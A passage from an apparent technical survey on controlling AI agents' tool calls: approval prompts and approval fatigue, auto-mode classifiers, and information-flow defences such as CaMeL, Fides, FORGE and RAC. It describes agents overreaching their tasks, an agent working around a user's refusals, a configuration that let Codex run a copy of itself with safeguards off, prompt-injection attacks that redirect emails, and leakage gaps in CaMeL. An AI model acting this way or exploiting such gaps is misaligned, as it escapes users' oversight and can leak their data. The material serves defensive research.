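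1. It marks all text from the page as untrusted.
2. Before an action that may be irreversible, ordinary code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any uploaded file from the form itself.
3. The browser displays these details on a card in its own interface, where the page cannot alter them. The default answer is "Deny".
4. Fixed rules raise the risk level if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or never asked for anything that would need such an action.
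5. When the request leaves the browser, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the request if they differ.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 without, using five open-weight models:

| Prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
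| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

A simulated user answered the prompts instead of a person, and when shown the card, it denied every action marked as elevated risk. The result shows that either the card exposed the attacks or the final comparison caught them, but a tired person might still click "Approve". Two of the models also account for 248 of the 293 trials.

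The ordinary prompt's 72 per cent still shows that attention doesn't help when the description is false, because the simulated user was attentive and approved most of the attacks anyway.

The published procedure for reading a form keeps only one recipient. If a form had Alice and Bob in separate fields, the procedure would drop one of them, so an office assistant's approval card would need to list every recipient.

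### Approving a plan, a call or a class of calls

Users can approve a whole plan before the agent starts, each call as it comes up, or a class of calls in advance.

| The user approves | The user can see | The user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The steps and their purpose | Arguments that the agent fills in later |
| A single call | The tool and its exact arguments | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
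| A class of calls | A category, such as spending money | Calls that nobody foresaw |

People seem to engage most with plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of prompts about single actions. Some of the plan rejections are probably about the software's design rather than permission. An approved plan limits the agent only if the controller checks later calls against it. For example, if the user approves a plan to email a summary to Alice, the controller still has to check that the email is addressed to her.

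An approval prompt can describe a single call accurately and still omit information the user needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, but the file contains raw invoice rows that the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

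Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four prompts:

| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
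| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With more information, people approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain: after adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

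The prompt repeats the user's restriction word for word, shows the exact action as recorded by a trusted monitor, states the combined effect in one sentence, and links that sentence to the events behind it. These principles would suit other prompts too.

Approving a class of calls should reduce approval prompts, but it can also weaken protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions a language model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or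 publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Sees what the model refers | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Sets rules by category | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw everything. Yan's experiment can't explain that difference. The rules also didn't reliably save time once setup time was included. Most people chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones.

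The second group's result is relevant to products that refer risky calls to a person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved 46 per cent of them. A good checker can therefore lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which used it to support making auto mode the default in August 2026. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

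The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, about 5 per cent. A rule requiring both to approve would therefore have blocked 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as when users stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Even the early rate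 was low, so fatigue from the session explains only part of the problem.

Developers may behave differently on their own code. The testers had no files to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who recognizes the name of a live database might stop. But a developer who has a deadline and has seen months of harmless prompts might be less careful than a paid tester. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

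The commands in Anthropic's experiment were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. The model-based checkers that Yang and colleagues tested approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions when the violation was a plausible action on the wrong target. Anthropic reported no false-block rate for this experiment, so it compares how often the testers and the classifier missed dangerous commands but not how often they blocked acceptable ones.

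Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who review manually may do so because their work is riskier.

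### Why independent studies found more careful users

People did better in the two independent experiments, although those are much smaller:

| Study | People | Unauthorized requests each person judged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | 1 in a long session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
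| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Participants in the independent studies only had to supervise, and a large share of the requests deserved refusal. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one bad command among many harmless ones, as most developers would. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while a developer often has to interpret a shell command. The higher rates suggest what people can do when reviewing is their only job.

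Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the others (67 per cent). A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so a code review would not catch it.

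Developers who knew about the risks didn't review requests more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more.

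For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent that they approved by default. These answers are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower.

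### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But because prompts so rarely change the outcome, users have a reason to remove them altogether.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. The announcement doesn't make clear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Sixty-two per cent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the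 checks off.

OpenAI saw the same pattern among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. The researchers argue that friction harms security because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Asking for approval too often can therefore lead to less checking than asking rarely.

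### Asking less often

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this tradeoff. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each one until reliability reaches 20 per cent. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, the safest setting referred 64 per cent of them to this reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Referring everything let 57 per cent through.

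The shape of this result comes from a formula that Turan assumed and did not fit to data from real people. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, but they were far from perfect at the start. The simulation supports asking less often, but it doesn't show how many prompts are safe.

An agent can ask the user for approval less often if only actions that would leave a sandbox need review. With Auto-review, a model handles those requests first, and Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Another option, used by Progent, is to ask only when a call would expand the agent's authority.

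An approval can also cover later calls if it has clear limits. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its MCP tools. It summarizes each call as a boundary

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩,

which records where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. If the user has already approved a boundary φ′ that contains the new one (φ ⊑ φ′), the call runs without a prompt. Otherwise ConLeash asks again and offers several scopes. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent search files in a sales folder. Later searches there run automatically, but a search of the whole home directory brings up a new prompt. For the office assistant, permission to send files from the approved folder to Alice would not extend to Bob.

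Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3 per cent of harmless calls run and caught 99.4 per cent of calls that exceeded an approval. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5 per cent. In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it had limits as when it covered the whole tool, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. The study is small, and a preference for permissions with limits doesn't show that people chose the right limits.

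Software could also propose such limits based on the user's past answers. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and be weak evidence of what the user wants. Asking the user to confirm the rule partly answers this objection, but it adds another prompt that a tired user may accept without reading.

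An agent can also group related calls into one request. An agent about to delete twelve old branches could ask once and list all twelve, so the user could spot one that belongs to a colleague. A prompt with only "delete 12 branches" would hide it. But a group shouldn't cover a whole task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than everything at the end, when an early mistake may already have spread.

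Refusals also need a clear scope. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "Don't read this password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password" are different instructions, but a plain "Deny" button doesn't show which one the user means.

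### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even as it makes auto mode the default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

The best argument for human review is that people know things no checker has access to. The owner of a database may know that a colleague still needs a table, even if nobody wrote it down. Review also takes little time when it is rare. Hossain and colleagues found a median of about 33 seconds per decision for the consequence prompt they tested, so five reviews a day would take less than three minutes.

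The main objection is that ordinary prompts elicit little of this knowledge, as suggested by the six extra commands that Anthropic's testers caught. High stakes don't guarantee attention either. Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven action types, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

A high-stakes review should therefore look different from the prompts that users have learnt to click through. It could show the true target and effect, as the Verifiable Action Card does, and default to refusal. Salerno and colleagues would also show whether and how the user can undo the action, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if they can't. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would reserve full prompts for irreversible actions.

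## Checks across several calls and the data that flows between them

Suppose a company lets its assistant read salary records to answer questions about pay, and also lets it email partners. A rule engine that judges each call separately would allow both calls, even if the email contained the salaries, because nothing in the second call shows that the text came from the first. To enforce a rule such as "salary data stays inside the company", a controller has to connect the two calls. It can label data and keep the labels attached as the agent uses the data, or keep a record of earlier events and check it before each new call.

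### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, meaning it came from a source an attacker can't tamper with.

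When a program combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets a label at least as strict as either:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the user and Alice may read the records, and the user and the finance team may read a budget. Only the user may then read a report that draws on both, and the report is trusted only if both sources are trusted.

Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the combined label of everything in its context. This is safe, but a single untrusted email makes all the model's later decisions untrusted.

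An agent that could never relax its labels would soon be unable to do much. Lowering the secrecy of data is called declassification. For example, a company may decide that it can publish the total of its invoices but not the invoices themselves. Raising the trust in data is called endorsement. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email that lists ten tasks for an agent. The user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten, instead of approving ten separate calls. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to release private data depends on the situation, which they think the user can judge better one call at a time.

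A system can also have rules for relaxing labels. One common rule lets private data out only if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, so that an attacker's text can't trigger the release. Another treats a yes-or-no answer as less dangerous than free text because it carries only one bit of information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such exceptions are hard to audit, since an intended exception and a real leak can look the same in a given run.

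### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which combines these labels with a plan fixed in advance. CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model receives only references to that content.

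Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. Separating the models protects the choice of calls but not the data in them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a document, and the colleague's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but the quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of the colleague's. The agent would then follow the plan but send the document to the attacker.

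CaMeL adds protection for the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns structured data, such as an email address.
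4. The interpreter stores each value with "capabilities", labels that record its sources and permitted readers, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

For the office assistant, the program might be:

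```
records = read_records("approved")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarize these records", records)
address = find_contact("Alice")
send_message(to=[address], body=summary)
```

This resembles the plan that ACE would write. However, ACE checks possible flows between apps before the program runs, while CaMeL checks the actual values at each call, so CaMeL can distinguish one recipient from another.

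### Where the copy to Bob fails

As with any fixed plan, the planted line about Bob cannot add a recipient because the plan is set before the line is read, but the quarantined model may repeat the line in the summary.

The labels matter when the plan has to take a recipient from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to "Alice and anyone else the records list as a contact". The quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the planted line, and the program adds it to the recipients. The values now have these labels:

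| Value | Source | Trusted | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `records` | The approved folder | No | The user and Alice |
| `summary` | `records`, through the quarantined model | No | The user and Alice |
| Alice's address | The company directory | Yes | Anyone in the company |
| Bob's address | `records`, through the quarantined model | No | The user and Alice |

A sensible policy for the mail tool has two conditions. Every address must come from a trusted source, and everyone who receives the message must be allowed to read it:

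recipients ⊆ readers(summary).

A message to Alice alone meets both conditions. The summary is untrusted, but the policy doesn't require the message body to be trusted. If it did, the assistant could never email a summary of a document written by an outsider.

A message to Alice and Bob fails both checks because Bob's address came from the records and {Alice, Bob} is not a subset of {the user, Alice}. The interpreter refuses the call before the mail tool runs.

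The two conditions stop different attacks. In the attack that gets past ACE, a malicious directory app supplies Bob's address as Alice's. The address would carry the label of a trusted source, so it would meet the first condition. The second condition would still stop the message, as long as the list of readers identifies people by address.

The first condition can also block legitimate recipients. If the records listed a real contact whom the user wanted to include, that address would be as untrusted as Bob's. CaMeL couldn't distinguish the two, so it would have to refuse both or ask the user.

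### CaMeL's results and costs

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either of two sets of AgentDojo results, but it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, in which it completed 53.6 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, and they measured 83.0 per cent for an undefended agent on the same model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to a common test setup, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

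Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. They also ran a second checker on these tasks, which helps explain the failures. In 22 tasks, the plan passed both checkers but didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix. In another 17, both checkers blocked the plan, so a stronger model would help only if it could find another plan that complied. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

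Planning is harder in CaMeL because the privileged model must write code to process results it hasn't seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL agents got reasonable results. Like other fixed plans, a CaMeL program can't carry out "do what Alice's email asks" unless it already has a branch for whatever the email contains.

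CaMeL is also much slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which attributes the extra time to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. Finally, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well, and says he found Amazon's permission system hard to understand even after two decades in computer security.

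CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialized agents. Running every agent under CaMeL, with no policies set, lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points.

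Better models also have less to gain from CaMeL on current tests. Without it, attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These attacks were fixed in advance, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a larger study in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every frontier model. GPT-5.5's result therefore doesn't show that CaMeL is redundant.

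### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues describe two ways a secret can leak despite CaMeL's labels. Both result from assuming that the interpreter tracks every flow of information.

The first involves a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL raises the label of a variable when the program changes it inside such a branch. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old value and label, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. An interpreter that follows only the executed path can't label an assignment that never ran.

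The second involves the policy check. Whether CaMeL blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each block may reveal one bit. One bit is usually tolerable, but CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary Python loop that it doesn't track, and enough retries could reveal the whole secret.

An attacker doesn't write CaMeL's programs, so they could exploit either gap only if the plan had a suitable structure. Still, the gaps show that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. To fix this, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every step of a computation carries its labels forward, and proved its guarantee with the proof checker Lean. An agent they built in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

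### Fides

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar labels but keeps the step-by-step loop. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's context, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the whole context takes on the stricter label.

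Fides can attempt requests that CaMeL's fixed plans can't handle, such as doing what Alice's email asks. The planner opens the email and then decides what to do next. Its decisions after reading the email are untrusted, so Fides blocks consequential calls or refers them to the user.

Under the policy Kolluri and colleagues describe, a tool may send data out only if the call comes from a trusted context or every recipient is allowed to read the data. Suppose the office assistant opens the records and reads the line about Bob. Its context is now untrusted, so it can send data only to people allowed to read it. Fides sends the summary to Alice, who may read it, but blocks a message to both Alice and Bob because Bob may not.

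With policy checks on, three attacks on Fides still counted as successful under AgentDojo's criteria, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none had broken the policy. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and follow what it read. Averaged over the four AgentDojo settings, Fides with GPT-4o completed 50 per cent of tasks with the checks on. A basic agent completed 42 per cent with the same checks and 84 per cent without them. The reasoning model o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o and increased Fides's lead over the basic agent from 8 to 16 percentage points.

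Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing these systems with an undefended agent is unfair, because a real product would ask the user to approve that agent's consequential calls. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete without asking the user. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3 per cent of tasks on its own, Fides completed 50.1 per cent, and their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1 per cent. Prudentia runs on Fides but tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner opens fewer variables unnecessarily.

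Fides controls the direct movement of secret data, but it isn't designed to stop an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter guarantee would block almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private.

### Rules about order

Labels on data can't express every rule about earlier steps. For example, a company may want an agent to run a security scan before it publishes code, even though no data passes from the scan to the publishing tool. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public projects and found that permissions often depend on the current state and the order of steps.

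CaMeL checks each call against its policies as the call happens. But it writes its plan as a program, so other software can examine the whole plan before the first call. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of possible states and runs a model checker, which explores every path through the diagram. In one of their examples, an agent that responds to security alerts must confirm that it has the right computer before disconnecting it, and must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens.

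The ticket rule has the same form as the payment rule, which Ray showed a call-by-call check can't enforce. An open ticket breaks the rule only once the agent has finished. CaMeLoT can reject a plan that never closes the ticket, but its proof covers only the plan, so the call to close the ticket could still fail when it runs.

If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that shows how, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans in a test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote most of the rules so that CaMeL couldn't express them, so the comparison shows a difference in which rules the two systems can check and gives little evidence of how often such faults occur. CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts known only at run time,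 such as who can currently read a shared file.

### Rules over a graph of events

When an agent plans step by step, a controller has no complete program to examine, but it can record what has happened so far. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which stores messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second, whereas a simple log shows only the order of events. This matters when several agents work at once, because consecutive log entries may come from different agents and be unrelated.

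Policies for FORGE are written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules that researchers first developed for querying databases. A rule against leaking private data, adapted from the paper, might be:

```
Influenced(x) :- FromOutsider(x).
Influenced(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Influenced(y).
Private(x)    :- FromPrivateFile(x).
Private(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).
Deny(x)       :- SendsOutside(x), Influenced(x), Private(x).
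```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event "influenced" if it depends on another influenced event, however many steps separate them. The last line blocks a message that goes outside the company, depends on an outsider's text and contains private data.

This rule would stop the copy to Bob, but it would also stop the message to Alice, who works for a partner company. The office assistant's policy needs a further condition that limits the rule to messages where some recipient isn't allowed to read the records. In Palumbo and colleagues' test of this kind of rule, the legitimate message went to someone inside the company, so the test didn't cover a case like Alice's. FORGE blocked the leak in all five attacks and allowed all five legitimate messages, while an agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the data every time.

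Combining FORGE with a prompt that repeats the user's request cut attack success on AgentDojo from 14.1 per cent with the prompt alone to 0.9 per cent. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent, though a stricter information-flow policy in the same test reduced it to 33.2 per cent. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the rules came from company policy, success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, and the median decision took less than a millisecond.

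*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also uses Datalog to track sensitive data. In its example, an agent tries to remove private details from a file, merges the file with another, copies the result and sends the copy. A check on only the copy's name would miss where its data came from.

### Runtime authorization consistency

An agent can also stray from its task without leaking anything. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for free meeting slots and allows the agent only to read a calendar. The agent reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context, decides there is a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. The agent's standing permissions cover all these calls, but the user authorized only the first. Zhang and colleagues call this authorization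 drift.

Their system, RAC, asks whether each pending call still follows from the steps it has accepted. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The tool's ordinary access controls allow the call.
- Every resource it uses comes from the grant or from the verified output of an accepted step.
- The call starts directly from the grant or continues from an accepted step in the same session.
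- The call goes no further than that starting point allows in its action, resources, purpose, delegation and conditions.

In the example, RAC accepts the calendar search but blocks the email search because it uses a resource outside the grant. A blocked step can't support later ones, so the agent can't justify the message to the colleague by pointing to the conflict. RAC also ignores the agent's own explanations and relies on facts the controller has observed.

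RAC missed none of the 1,008 test workflows it should have blocked, while the best alternative, which combined fixed rules with a history of calls, missed 509. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of drift that RAC's rules cover. On a selected subset of plans written by language models, RAC caught 92.8 per cent of violations and the best alternative caught 68.8 per cent.

The prototype blocks any call that continues from more than one earlier step. This would be a problem for the office assistant, whose message combines a summary of the records with an address from the directory. RAC could accept the message if the grant already contained Alice's address, but agents generally need to combine results. RAC also takes the grant as given, so it would preserve an overly broad grant.

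### Limits on repeated actions

A small transfer may be harmless once but could empty an account if repeated 500 times. The draft standard *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a permission check that gives each request a risk score and raises the score as an agent repeats itself. A signed ledger records the agent's history.

Fernandez tested 500 transfer requests, each acceptable on its own. A version of the check without memory approved all 500. The version with memory approved 2, began referring requests for review after 3 and began refusing them after 11. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's activity together, so frequent harmless calls in one setting could lead to refusals in another. The current version counts activity separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource.

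Because each agent has a separate count, two agents acting on the same resource get two approvals each. Fernandez presents this as a strength, because total activity grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Separate counts are adequate for slowing repeated requests, but not for enforcing a limit that several agents must share.

### One purchase shared by two agents

Suppose a user lets the assistant buy one keyboard for up to $80, and the assistant has two other agents try different shops. Both find a suitable keyboard at about the same time. Agent A requests permission to buy, and the controller approves because one purchase remains. Before A has paid, agent B makes the same request and is approved for the same reason. Both agents then buy a keyboard, exceeding the user's limit even though each check was correct when it ran.

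The limit has to belong to the grant, not to each agent, and the controller must check it and reduce it in one indivisible step. This is called an atomic reservation:

if remaining ≥ 1, set remaining to remaining − 1 and record who holds the reservation; otherwise refuse.

No other request can run between the check and the reduction. If A reserves the purchase first, none remain for B. Zhou and Zhang point out that a published result on combining session limits, for a system called Bounded Agents, assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time. Atomic reservation is a way to make that assumption true.

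A timeout creates another problem. Suppose A sends the payment and gets no reply. The shop may never have received it, or it may have taken the money and lost the connection before replying. If the controller treats the missing reply as a failed payment and releases the reservation, B may buy a second keyboard. If A sends the payment again as a new order, the shop may charge the user twice.

The controller should therefore keep the reservation and let A retry with the same order identifier, which a suitable shop uses to recognize a repeated request:

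| Event | Purchases remaining | State of A's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A reserves the purchase | 0 | Held |
| B asks to buy, and the controller refuses | 0 | Held |
| A sends order 17 and gets no reply | 0 | Outcome unknown |
| A sends order 17 again | 0 | Outcome unknown |
| The shop confirms the original order | 0 | Spent |

If the shop instead confirms that the order failed and can no longer go through, the controller can release the reservation and let B try. If the shop can't recognize repeated orders or report their status, the controller should keep the reservation and ask the user to find out what happened. The reservation can safely expire automatically before A sends the payment, but not afterwards.

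The same method works for money. The controller reserves the full $80 before the purchase and returns $15 to the budget if the keyboard costs $65.

### Wrong labels, missing events and permitted harm

All these checks depend on someone labelling the data correctly. The running example treats the directory as trusted, but if people can edit their own entries, Bob could change his name to Alice, and only the list of permitted readers would stop the message. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline for the benchmark, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

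Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A main agent summarized data from a database agent and included the summary in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as the user's own words, so its privileged model read an attacker's text and added an email to its plan. The system as a whole broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent followed them. The repair sends trusted instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the labels on the data. On their version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the repair. The repair lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

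A history-based check has a similar weakness if its record is incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and accurately records every relevant event and dependency. If a script opens its own network connection, FORGE may not intercept messages sent over it. An unnecessary arrow in the graph can block a harmless call, but a missing one can hide the link between a private file and the message that contains it.

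Even with correct labels and a complete record, an agent can do harm within a permitted flow. A planted line in the records could make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary. The message to Alice would still have the right recipient and contain only information she may read, so CaMeL and Fides would both send it. Kolluri and colleagues add that the model can misread the request or invent facts even without an attack. Requiring the message body to be trusted would stop the planted line from reaching Alice, but the assistant would then need the user's approval to send her any summary of the records.

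## Identity, credentials and delegation

The mail service that delivers the assistant's summary receives a request and a credential, such as a password or token, that shows what the sender may do. It doesn't receive the labels or event records that systems such as CaMeL and FORGE keep, so the requests it accepts depend on whose credential the agent holds and how much that credential covers.

### On whose authority a call runs

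An agent can act with the user's authority. For example, a user can sign in to a mail service and authorize the agent to act for them, and the service then applies the user's own permissions. But most users can do far more than a single task needs, so the agent may be able to email anyone the user can.

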